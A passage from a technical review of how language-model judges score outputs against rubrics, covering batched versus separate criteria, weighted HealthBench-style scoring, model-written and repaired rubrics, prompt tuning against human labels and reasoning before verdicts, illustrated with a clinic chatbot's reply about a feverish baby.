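| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| One overall score, with three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |

Batching was very harmful here because both judges drifted towards answering yes to everything. On the essays, its effect was smaller and less uniform. With Llama, separate calls did significantly better than batching on 11 of 13 criteria, but with GPT-4o they did significantly better on six and significantly worse on four.

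Newer judges seem to handle batching much better, at least on short texts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human-labelled texts in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, once with separate calls and once with the whole rubric in one call. Batching raised accuracy in 13 of the 27 comparisons, lowered it in 11 and made no difference in three. It cut the number of calls from 5,003 to 1,021 and the cost by 19% to 45%, depending on the model. The cost fell less than the number of calls because a judge still has to write a verdict and an explanation for every criterion.

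Only two of these changes were clearly significant after correction for the number of tests, and both favoured batching. On essays by learners of English, Luna's accuracy rose by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. Both judges had scored the essays too low and gave higher scores with the batched rubric, so part of the gain probably comes from a shifted threshold rather than closer reading. Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

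The length of the material is a likely reason other results differ. The longest text in seven of the nine sets Rao and Callison-Burch used has 1,114 words. Peng and colleagues found that batching had small, mixed effects on research reports. On the long coding records, however, all six judges they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. The judge then has to search one long record for several kinds of evidence at once. Length can't explain the collapse on instruction-following, because those outputs were short. The age of the judges is a more plausible cause there, since neither GPT-4o nor Llama 3.1 is a reasoning model.

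The money saved by batching could also pay for repeated verdicts. Peng and colleagues took the majority of several votes by the same judge and found that three to five votes gave most of the possible improvement, with larger gains on the coding records. Votes from different models might also correct the errors that one judge makes every time, because the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on the reports and 21% on the coding records. But when Rao and Callison-Burch combined the verdicts of different models, the panel never significantly beat its best member. On graded criteria, their judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels, so a panel could correct few of their errors.

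### Turning the verdicts into a total

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health chatbots, is a prominent example of an itemised rubric. The UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench* documentation counts 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, or about ten for each conversation. Physicians wrote the criteria, and each carries points, positive for something the reply should do and negative for something it should avoid. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, describes the scoring rule. The judge decides whether each criterion is met, and the score is the points of all the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive points:

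S = (sum of pᵢ over the criteria met) / (sum of all positive pᵢ)

Suppose the clinic adopts this rule, and a reply sends the seven-week-old to a doctor but also tells the mother how much paracetamol to give:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the baby to a doctor the same day | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| A parent without medical training can follow it | +5 | Yes | 5 |
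| Lists the signs that call for an ambulance | +5 | No | 0 |
| Gives a dose of a medicine | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The score is 7/20, or 0.35. If the judge overlooks the dose, the score becomes 15/20, or 0.75. A wrong verdict on the ambulance criterion instead would raise it only to 0.60. A wrong verdict shifts the total in proportion to the points its criterion carries, so average accuracy over all criteria is a poor guide to how far off a total may be.

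Suppose the judge has a 20% chance of getting each of the four verdicts wrong, independently of the others. All four are then right only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and the score's standard deviation is 0.29. Averaging over 5,000 such conversations almost eliminates these random errors, so a benchmark can still rank chatbots well with a judge that is unreliable on individual replies. Averaging doesn't help a clinic that decides whether to block each reply individually, and it doesn't remove errors that all point the same way.

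An error rate of 20% is not far from that of current low-cost judges on this benchmark. According to the National Law Review's *HealthBench* article, the 262 physicians who worked on the benchmark also helped check the model's grading against human judgement. The check uses physicians' labels of whether a reply meets a criterion, and it can be repeated with any new judge. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated it on 406 verdicts, treating the physicians' majority label as correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the majority on 79.6% of verdicts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 70.4%.

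Some of the mismatches reflect disagreement among the physicians. On 50 verdicts with labels from at least three physicians, a single physician matched the others 87.3% of the time. With batched criteria, Gemini reached 86.5%, DeepSeek 81.7% and Luna 62.7%. These verdicts cover only 20 replies, and Luna's is the only gap too large to attribute to chance. Still, two inexpensive judges came close to a physician and another did not, so a successful check of one grader doesn't show that its replacement will perform as well. Rao and Callison-Burch note that HealthBench's developers refined the criteria for their grader, which may make agreement with physicians higher than it would be on a clinic's own wording.

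Weighting criteria by importance can make an overall score depend more on the choice of judge. *Autorubric* (2026) compared the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 weighted criteria for research reports from three systems. The two judges agreed least on minor criteria, with a kappa of 0.48, against 0.57 for criteria of middle weight and 0.53 for the most important. Giving minor criteria less weight therefore removes some noise. But on reports from the best system, kappa for the most important criteria was only 0.31, so when strong systems are compared, the largest weights fall on the criteria where the result depends most on which model is judging.

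Even when every verdict is correct, a weighted sum can rank a dangerous reply above a safer one, because enough minor merits can outweigh a serious mistake. The original reply, which tells the mother to wait two days, meets only the plain-language criterion and scores 5/20, or 0.25. If the clinic adds three criteria worth 5 points each, for a friendly tone, advice on feeding and advice on clothing, that reply meets all three and its score rises to 20/35, or 0.57. A brusque reply that sends the baby to a doctor in plain words, but meets no other criterion, scores 15/35, or 0.43.

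Pareto dominance is one way to avoid choosing weights, and Huynh and colleagues used it to compare itemised essay scores with overall ones. One essay counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This leaves many pairs unranked. Neither the brusque reply nor the friendly one dominates, for example, because the brusque one is safer but less friendly, even though the clinic clearly prefers one of them.

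The human scores in the same study can be used to test whether combined answers recover overall quality when no model judge is involved. On instruction-following, the same experts gave overall scores and answered the yes/no questions, yet τ between their overall scores and their share of "yes" answers was only about 0.53. Their overall impression evidently included things that a count of satisfied requirements leaves out, such as how much each requirement matters. On the essays, τ between overall scores and Pareto rankings was 0.59 to 0.68. These figures are harder to interpret, because different people gave the two sets of scores and the criteria didn't quite match. For instance, the itemised rubric scored spelling and grammar, which the raters who gave overall scores had been told to ignore.

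### Direct comparisons with a single score

In the instruction-following results above, the holistic prompt beat separate questions for both judges (0.536 against 0.464 for GPT-4o). This is weaker evidence against itemised rubrics than it looks, because Huynh and colleagues compared the holistic judge with the experts' overall scores but the itemised judge with their yes/no answers. They suggest that the itemised result suffers because a count of yes answers ignores the weights of the requirements. But the human labels in that comparison are itemised too, so missing weights shouldn't put the judge at a particular disadvantage. Ties among the yes/no labels may matter more. If τ was computed on individual answers, as their description suggests, even a perfect judge with finely graded scores could not exceed 0.71 against those labels.

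The researchers attribute some of the differences on the essays to the complexity of the rubrics. One assignment's holistic rubric combined several difficult decisions in each score description. On that assignment, GPT-4o agreed with people better on four of the five separate criteria (0.45 to 0.50) than on the overall score (0.44). With the simpler rubrics of the other two assignments, it agreed with people better on the overall score than on any separate criterion. This makes sense, because splitting a question helps less when it is already simple. But Llama did not show the same pattern. On the complex rubric, it agreed with people better on the overall score (0.576) than on any of the five separate criteria.

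Adding examples and context to separate calls raised GPT-4o's agreement on every criterion of the itemised essay rubrics. The examples came from the same assignment as the essays being judged and used the same scoring guide. On instruction-following, the examples answered different questions from the ones being judged and made almost no difference to the itemised prompt's results. Suitable examples are hard to find when each itemised rubric is written for a single case.

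Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, come down firmly on the side of a single score. They tested five methods with five judges, all from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation. The texts came from four benchmarks with expert grades:

- PERSUADE: 235 argumentative essays by school students.
- HarmBench: 596 responses to requests for harmful behaviour.
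- BioTAQ: 48 answers to specialist biology questions.
- TwistDNA: 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA.

The single-rubric method gives the model the experts' rubric in one call. Criteria decomposition has a model turn that rubric into a tree of weighted criteria. The list-of-items method checks each item on an expert's list in its own call and adds up the results. The other two methods change the prompt instead of splitting the judgement. Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric, and prompt optimisation uses a program called DSPy to search for the wording that gives the smallest error on a set of artificial answers.

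The measure is the average distance from the expert grade as a share of the scale, so 0.10 means half a point on a scale from 0 to 5. Averaging the published errors over the five judges gives:

| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.168 | 0.058 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.156 | 0.257 | not run | not run |
| List of items | not run | not run | 0.146 | 0.092 |
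| Metaprompting | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.190 |

The report's table is better evidence for keeping the rubric whole than its headline figure. In the table, decomposition did worse than the single rubric for every judge on both benchmarks, and on HarmBench GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.235. The headline figure, that the single rubric reduces error by 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the judges with weaker models, GPT-4.1 nano and an older model trained for grading. Those models also used the single rubric, so the figure doesn't measure the benefit of keeping it whole.

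But this form of decomposition does more than split the judgment, because a model wrote the criteria and a program fitted their weights to 85 artificial answers that may not resemble real ones. HarmBench is also poorly suited to splitting, since the human graders mostly had to decide only whether the response carried out the harmful request. A sum over nine subcriteria can give a middling score to a refusal or a full success.

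The list-of-items method, which used criteria written by experts, did much better. On BioTAQ its average error was lower than the single rubric's, but nearly all of the improvement came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. The other four judges averaged 0.144 with either method. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini improved slightly, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got slightly worse. On TwistDNA the method did worse than the single rubric for all five judges.

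Prompt optimisation can make a judge much less accurate when the search tests its prompts on artificial answers. On HarmBench it left GPT-4.1 mini's error almost unchanged (0.116 against 0.114) but raised GPT-4.1's from 0.098 to 0.469. On TwistDNA four of the five judges had the same error, 0.188, which suggests that the optimised prompts made them give the same scores whatever the agent had done. Dev and colleagues attribute these results to overfitting, meaning that the search found wording that suited the artificial answers and little else.

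Other studies of grading have mixed results. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports its best agreement on a dataset with one overall score, while on ELLIPSE, where the judge scores six traits, the best weighted kappa was 0.321. But the two datasets have different essays and raters, and ELLIPSE is hard for people too. Rao and Callison-Burch found that one ELLIPSE rater reaches a weighted kappa of only 0.50 against the others. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which covers student answers in economics and medicine, replacing one human rater with a model did not lower the group's agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. With the best model, agreement on the overall score was also mostly high across all eight tasks. But the researchers computed that score by adding up the separate ratings instead of asking human raters for it directly, so the result is weak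 evidence of how well models match a person's overall impression.

### Splitting the right thing

A judge can also split the wrong side of a comparison. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had judges decide whether an answer was fully, partly or not supported by a reference answer. One prompt told the judge to break the answer into single claims and check each against the reference. Another told it to break the reference into claims and check whether the answer covered them. A holistic prompt listed correctness and completeness among its criteria and told the judge not to split anything. On ASQA, a set of questions whose full answer has several parts, accuracy was:

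| Judge | Splits the answer | Holistic | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

Half of the answers in this test were incomplete. A judge that lists only the claims in an answer can find them all correct and not notice what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer into claims and 87% when it split the reference, which used 28% more tokens than the holistic prompt. On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers contain false claims instead of omissions, splitting the answer worked as well as the holistic prompt or slightly better.

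The large gains depend on a strict standard of completeness. Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping only half of the reference's parts, so they had almost exactly the flaw that the reference-splitting prompt checks for. When he labelled 60 items himself, he accepted nine of the incomplete answers as good enough, and the ranking of the methods reversed. The methods differed by only one to four items, but a checklist made from a long reference can clearly penalise answers for omitting things nobody needed.

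The claims in the reply about the seven-week-old would probably each pass a check. Fevers are common in babies, and it is sensible to offer feeds and dress the baby lightly. The reply's fault is mainly what it leaves out, so the list of things to check has to come from the clinic's rule, and it has to be specific. When Dhole had small Qwen models choose between physicians' replies and bad ones, criteria written for the particular conversation worked better than general ones such as "accuracy", which both replies often satisfied. The test makes specific criteria look somewhat better than they are, because a model had written the bad replies to satisfy criteria from other conversations.

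Separate verdicts are worth the extra computation when the standard consists of separate requirements, people have written those requirements down, and the rule for combining the verdicts matches how those people would decide. They also suit long material, where each criterion needs its own search, and weaker judges that lose track of a list of criteria. For a familiar overall quality in a short text, one overall score takes less computation and is usually at least as good.

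A weighted sum is the wrong rule for the clinic's standard, because a reply must meet all three criteria to be acceptable. Suppose each verdict is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A reply that fails only the criterion about seeing a doctor then passes about 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9), however friendly it is. A reply that meets all three criteria passes 73% of the time (0.9³), which would fall to 35% with ten criteria. The clinic should therefore keep the list of compulsory criteria short. It could judge the criterion about the doctor in a separate call, with a few repeat votes, and judge tone and clarity together in a single call that can't override that verdict.

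## Rubrics written or repaired by models

People wrote most of the criteria discussed so far, and the work is slow. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, report more than 2,800 hours of human work on a benchmark of 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, which comes to over an hour per criterion. A model can write criteria in seconds, and it can also edit a rubric that people have written. The possible operations differ in whether they bring in anything new from people:

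| Operation | What the model works from | New human information |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a rubric | A description of the task, sometimes with sample outputs | None, unless the samples come with human ratings |
| Clarifying a rubric | The existing text, sometimes with judges' verdicts | None |
| Tuning a prompt against labels | The existing text and outputs that people have graded | The grades |

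A rubric that a model writes from a task description contains only what was in that description or in the model's weights. It can still help by making the judge use knowledge it would otherwise leave unused. If the clinic asked a current model for criteria, the model might well mention fever in very young babies, because medical texts cover it. But the model would have no information about this clinic's rule against its chatbot giving doses.

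### Rubrics from a task description

In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote rubrics for four datasets that people had already rated. Most rubrics had five to seven criteria. When the prompt included no examples, the average share of the models' distinct criteria that matched a human criterion was 91% for conversations, 87% for assistant replies, 73% for biomedical summaries and 61% for news summaries.

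These percentages measure the share of the models' criteria that match a human one, but not the share of the human criteria that the models found. A rubric whose only criterion was "a parent can follow it" would score 100% against the clinic's three criteria while missing the two about safety.

The five models agreed with one another when they used a shared rubric to score conversations, but not when they used one to score biomedical summaries. With criteria that Llama wrote, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.73 and 0.81 on the conversations. On the summaries it was between −0.11 and 0.18, whether Llama or GPT-4o wrote the criteria. The models also did poorly on the summaries with human rubrics, where their scores correlated with human scores at only −0.09 to 0.30, so the main problem was probably the material.

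Siro and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that models interpret their own rubrics better than human ones. They measured the correlation between a model's scores with and without examples in the scoring prompt. Averaged over all models and datasets, it was 0.71 with the models' own rubrics and 0.76 with human ones. They compared the models' scores with human scores only for the human rubrics, so we can't tell from the study whether a self-written rubric brings a model's verdicts closer to people's.

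### Short examples and long elaborations

Sharma and colleagues tested two ways of extending criteria that people had written. One added a few short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant policy. The other had a model rewrite each criterion with extra qualifiers and examples. They compared the judge's verdicts with those of experts using macro F1. For each verdict, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the cases that deserve it the judge finds, and the macro version averages over the verdicts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and yes/no verdicts, the results were:

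| Reports written by | Criteria alone | With short examples | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |

The short examples helped a little, while the model's elaborations reduced agreement almost to chance, about 0.5. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed what the criteria meant. For example, a model might expand the clinic's first criterion to "clearly explains why fever is serious in young babies and directs the parent to prompt medical care". The brusque reply "Take her to a doctor today" would then fail, though the clinic would accept it. RAND found similar results with metaprompting, where a model rewrites the rubric.

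### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a more careful kind of repair. If several judges apply the same clause to the same text and reach different verdicts, the clause may be ambiguous, and finding such clauses takes no human labels. Their procedure works as follows:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits each rubric into separate clauses. HealthBench's 34 criteria stay as they are, which makes 75 clauses in all.
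2. Five judges give a verdict on every clause for about a fifth of the texts, with a short reason.
3. A program calculates how often the ten possible pairs of judges disagree on each clause. It selects the most disputed clauses, up to five for each quality and never more than half.
4. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, after seeing the texts that split the judges and the reasons they gave. If there are texts that all five judges passed and others that all five failed, the new clause includes up to two pairs of them as examples.

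The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored the remaining texts under six conditions. The texts were news summaries from SummEval, medical conversations from HealthBench and ordinary conversations from USR. Han and Kim used human labels only to evaluate the results. In the table, α is the judges' agreement with each other, and the other column for each dataset gives the panel's agreement with people.

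| Rubric | SummEval α | SummEval τ | HealthBench α | HealthBench F1 | USR α | USR ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.375 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| Published judging method | 0.541 | 0.506 | 0.369 | 0.619 | 0.670 | 0.728 |
| Rewritten once, without judges' verdicts | 0.570 | 0.501 | 0.389 | 0.689 | 0.647 | 0.732 |
| Split into clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.358 | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.730 |
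| Split, disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 | 0.362 | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| Split, other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 | 0.359 | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.748 |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement between judges by 0.069 over the original rubric (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), so any real improvement there was probably very small.

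The bottom row of the table is a control, in which the same editor followed the same instructions on an equal number of clauses drawn at random from those the procedure had not selected. The control is needed because adding examples and context can raise agreement whichever clause they go to, so the rise of 0.069 alone wouldn't show that the choice of clauses mattered. Rewriting the disputed clauses raised α by 0.090 over the split rubric that both versions started from, while rewriting the control clauses raised it by 0.016. The attached examples can't explain this difference, because 16 of the 23 control clauses received them and only 12 of the 23 disputed ones did. Disagreement does seem to identify clauses that judges read differently.

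The editor belongs to the same family as three of the judges, which might have made its wording easier for them to agree on. But agreement also rose among the three small judges from different companies, from a weighted kappa of 0.578 to 0.654.

Neither HealthBench nor USR showed an effect that met the criterion Han and Kim had set in advance, a change in α of at least 0.05 with an interval that excludes zero. These null results are weak evidence against the procedure. On HealthBench, the editor changed only five of the 34 criteria, which accounted for 15% of the verdicts. On USR, α rose by only 0.027. The finding that judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people therefore comes from SummEval alone. In all three datasets, judges agreed with people slightly more under the control rubric than under the targeted one, but each difference was small enough to be chance.

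Changing a rubric can make judges agree more with each other but less with the clinic. Suppose the chatbot tells the mother to ring the clinic's nurse line today. Three judges decide that this doesn't count as sending the baby to a doctor, which is what the clinic intended, and two decide that it does. The editor has to choose a reading, but it can't work out from the verdicts which one the clinic meant. If it writes that a call to the nurse is enough, all five judges will accept the reply, and a split vote with the right majority will become a unanimous wrong verdict.

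Some disputes can be settled without a human. For example, one HealthBench criterion is met only if a reply asks no follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply made up of questions failed this criterion, but then marked the criterion as met. The criterion's text already determines the right answer, so clearer wording might be enough to prevent the error. When a criterion is ambiguous, Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreement to find the ambiguous clauses, and a few human labels or the annotators' original instructions to decide how to word them.

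Their single rewrite of the whole rubric, made without the judges' verdicts, changed agreement with humans by less than 0.01 on every dataset. It did not cause the damage that Sharma and colleagues saw, probably because the instructions forbade the editor to add requirements.

### Agreement based on surface features

Judges can also agree because they all reward the same superficial qualities. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives the example of an investment pitch for a company offering paid tutoring to schoolchildren in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 9.3, praising its professional tone and confident figures. Neither pointed out that China had banned such businesses in 2021.

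Song and colleagues then had each judge write down its knowledge of the subject and any biases that might affect its judgment, and build its own rubric from these notes. Claude's score for the pitch fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1's was 3.7, while Gemini's stayed at 9.9. At least two judges therefore had relevant knowledge that they had not used with the ordinary rubric. This is the strongest argument for letting a model write criteria, though the method didn't help with Gemini.

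Song and colleagues tried the procedure on the outputs of two models for 100 writing tasks, and the correlation between judges' scores fell by 34% for one model's outputs and 21% for the other's. They take this as evidence that the earlier agreement rested on surface features. But each judge now had a different rubric, and judges who measure different things will disagree even if each measures carefully. In a further test, the correlation averaged 0.24 when the judges wrote their rubrics separately. Giving them the same five headings, such as "content" and "style", raised it to 0.62, although each judge still wrote its own criteria under them. Because the study has no human ratings of the texts, it can't show which scores were more accurate.

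The judges' average scores ranked 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual outputs correlated at only 0.72.

### Tuning a prompt against human labels

Human labels can show which reading of a clause people had in mind. Chu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization*, use them in a system called GradeOpt, which looks for the grading guideline with the highest accuracy on answers that people have scored:

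G* = arg max (1/N) Σ 1[F(G, xᵢ) = yᵢ], over all guidelines G

F is the grading model, xᵢ is one of N answers, and yᵢ is its human score. The bracketed term counts as 1 if the two scores match and 0 if they don't. There are far too many possible guidelines to try them all, so GradeOpt improves one in rounds:

1. The grading model scores a batch of answers and gives its reasoning.
2. The system picks out the answers whose scores differ from the human ones.
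3. A model with a second prompt, the "reflector", looks for the causes of these errors and suggests changes.
4. A model with a third prompt, the "refiner", works the suggestions into the guideline as extra rules.
5. The next round starts with the new guideline and another batch.

One of the questions asks teachers what a pupil seems to understand about proportion. The experts' rubric gives one point for an accurate mention or implicit understanding of the key concept. GradeOpt added a rule that any accurate mention earns the point, even without detailed analysis or evidence from the pupil's work. The graders had already been scoring answers this way, and the rule makes their standard explicit for the judge.

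Chu and colleagues tested GradeOpt on school pupils' science answers and on teachers' answers about teaching mathematics. They report that it was more accurate and agreed more closely with human graders than the other methods they tried, and that its accuracy on new answers improved over the rounds of refinement. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) extends the method by adding selected question-and-answer pairs to the refinement. These could supply the grader's reasons for a score, which labels lack.

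That gap also makes overfitting likely, because many rules can fit the same few labels. If the word "today" happens to appear in every acceptable reply in the clinic's labelled set and in none of the unacceptable ones, a rule requiring that word will fit the set perfectly. But it will wrongly reject "Take her to a doctor this afternoon".

Choosing the best of many prompts also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 80%, and the clinic tests them on 50 labelled replies. If their errors are independent, the best one will score about 90% by luck. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) notes this bias in its own prompt search and reports final results on a separate test set. Such a set must also be large enough. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that adding graded examples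 to a judge's prompt raised its alignment with human scores from 0.80 to 0.86, but the test set had only ten items, so a few changed scores could produce the gain. The labels must be realistic too, as RAND's searches against artificial answers showed.

A search may even remove an important rule. If only two of the clinic's 100 labelled replies concern a feverish young baby, deleting the fever rule loses at most two correct verdicts, and the search will accept that loss if the new prompt gains three elsewhere. Acharya and colleagues let users mark parts of a prompt that the search may not edit. In their stress test, search methods without this protection dropped required clauses to raise the measured score. Even with the protection, edits elsewhere in the prompt can change how the model applies the marked text.

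### Locking and filtering criteria

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a system meant to stop judges from reinterpreting a rubric each time they use it. A model first turns the human rubric into a detailed checklist, which the software keeps fixed for all texts. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence, which the software checks against the text. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored texts then converts the marks into a score on the human scale.

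To see how much the 200 labels contributed, Hong and colleagues also used them to adjust the scores of a judge that simply gave one overall score. The weighted kappas with GPT-4o mini as the judge were:

| Texts | One overall score | Overall score, adjusted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| English learners' essays (DREsS) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
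| Descriptions of data (WebNLG) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |

The adjustment alone produced about a third of the gain on the essays and just over half on the other texts. The locked checklist doesn't necessarily explain the rest, because the statistical model in RULERS weighs several separate scores, while the adjusted judge supplies only one. When Hong and colleagues removed the lock and kept the other parts, kappa fell by 0.02 to 0.07, often little more than the uncertainty of the estimates. Locking probably improves consistency a little, but it can't correct a vague or incomplete rubric, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. It also preserves any misreading from the first step.

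Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, discard disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. They estimate how consistently judges can apply a criterion as

q̂ = (1 + number of outputs on which all judges agree) / (2 + number of outputs judged)

At the strictest threshold, 0.8, the filter keeps a criterion if the judges agree on nine of ten outputs (10/12, or 0.83) and drops it if they agree on only eight (9/12, or 0.75). On legal tasks, this filter raised the kappa between the judges' majority verdict and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743.

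Part of that rise may come from dropping the harder questions. On two sets of financial tasks, the same threshold removed more than half of the criteria. The estimate is also a poor guide to human agreement. On the legal tasks, the correlation between the two was only 0.127. The judges on those tasks said that a criterion was met 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people, and a filter based on agreement can't detect leniency that all the judges share. If the clinic's judges disagreed about the fever criterion, the filter might remove it, when the clinic should instead ask its nurses what the criterion should say.

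## Asking the judge to reason before its verdict

Even with the clinic's rule in its prompt, a judge has to apply it by working out that seven weeks is less than three months, that 38.4 °C is above 38 °C, and that advice to ring a doctor after two days of fever doesn't get the baby seen today. A judge that must answer in one word has to do all of this within the computation that produces the word. Writing the reasoning first lets a judge take one step at a time and use each result in the next.

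Researchers apply the name "chain-of-thought" to several practices that affect the verdict in different ways:

| Practice | What the model writes | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation steps | A list of steps for the whole task, before it sees any output to judge | The same as a longer rubric |
| Explanation first | An analysis of this output, then the score | The score depends on the analysis |
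| Score first | The score, then an explanation of it | The explanation comes too late to change the score |
| Built-in reasoning | A long working-out that its training has taught it to produce before it answers | The answer depends on the working-out |

An evaluation step for the clinic might be "Find the baby's age and temperature in the parent's message." The judge gets the same steps with every reply. Only built-in reasoning or an explanation written before the verdict gives it an analysis of the particular reply to draw on.

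### Checking an answer and committing to an argument

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where reasoning helped a judge catch an error. Two answers to a maths problem differed on how many times 7 divides into 50 factorial (50 × 49 × 48 and so on down to 1). A judge that wrote only a short explanation chose the wrong answer because the steps in that answer were more detailed. With its reasoning mode on, the judge worked out the count itself. Seven of the numbers up to 50 are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second 7, which makes eight. The judge then found that the more detailed answer had undercounted the 7s in 49.

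But reasoning also commits the judge to one line of argument. Leaving out the parts of the prompt that stay the same, the probability of a score y for an output x is a sum over all the arguments z that the judge might write:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

A single run uses just one of these arguments. The variance of the score splits into two parts:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | z)] + Var(E[y | z])

When a judge reasons before its verdict, the uncertainty in its score has two parts. The first is the uncertainty that remains after the judge has written an argument, and the second is how much the expected score varies from one argument to another. A single run shows only the first part, so the judge tends to look more certain than it would over many runs.

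Reasoning before the verdict can remove useful information about the judge's uncertainty. Suppose the judge scores two replies out of 5. Reply A gets a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 5 with probability 0.45, while reply B gets a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 3 with probability 0.45. The replies tie on their most likely score, 4, but A has a mean of 4.45 and B has a mean of 3.55. Now suppose the judge first writes that each reply is good but not outstanding, which raises the probability of a 4 to 0.99 in both cases. The means become 4.01 and 3.99, so A's lead almost disappears.

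### The first experiments

G-Eval, a judging method that Liu, Iter and colleagues published in 2023, combined evaluation steps with averaged scores. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) explains that the model receives the task description and the criteria for a quality such as coherence, followed by the line "Evaluation steps:", and continues with a numbered list. That list then goes into the prompt for every text, and the judge must reply with only a number. Liu and colleagues called the list "auto chain-of-thought", although the judge writes no reasoning about the text it scores.

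They reported that the list brought GPT-4's ratings of summaries closer to human ones, but Chiang and Lee point out that the correlations often differed by less than 0.02. Chiang and Lee repeated the comparison with ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and added prompts that asked for an explanation. Each score was the average of 20 runs. Averaging their published Pearson correlations over the four qualities in each dataset gives:

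| Prompt | Summaries (SummEval) | Conversations (TopicalChat) |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.347 | 0.442 |
| Score only, with evaluation steps | 0.386 | 0.430 |
| Free answer | 0.434 | 0.541 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.498 | 0.537 |
| Explanation, then score | 0.524 | 0.603 |

The evaluation steps improved the ratings of three qualities of summaries but worsened those of fluency. For conversations, the steps made no significant difference for three qualities. For the fourth, whether a reply is based on the facts provided, they lowered the correlation from 0.358 to 0.311. Chiang and Lee explain that the steps often only paraphrased criteria already in the prompt.

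Explaining the score helped much more, but most of the improvement can't have come from the reasoning. A language model writes from left to right, so in the score-first prompt the number was fixed before the explanation began. That prompt still produced about 85% of the total gain on summaries and 59% on conversations. Even the free-answer prompt, which replaced "score only" with an open question about the text, raised nearly all the correlations, although ChatGPT mostly still replied with a bare number. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model prompted to explain its rating gives one that is easier to explain. An experiment that changes "score only" to "explain, then score" therefore measures the effect of the new wording as well as the effect of reasoning.

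Judges sometimes do better when they give the verdict before the explanation. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the open model OLMo2-32B agreed better with human annotations when it gave its score first. The researchers needed only the score, so putting it first also cut each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10.

### Averaging over the possible scores

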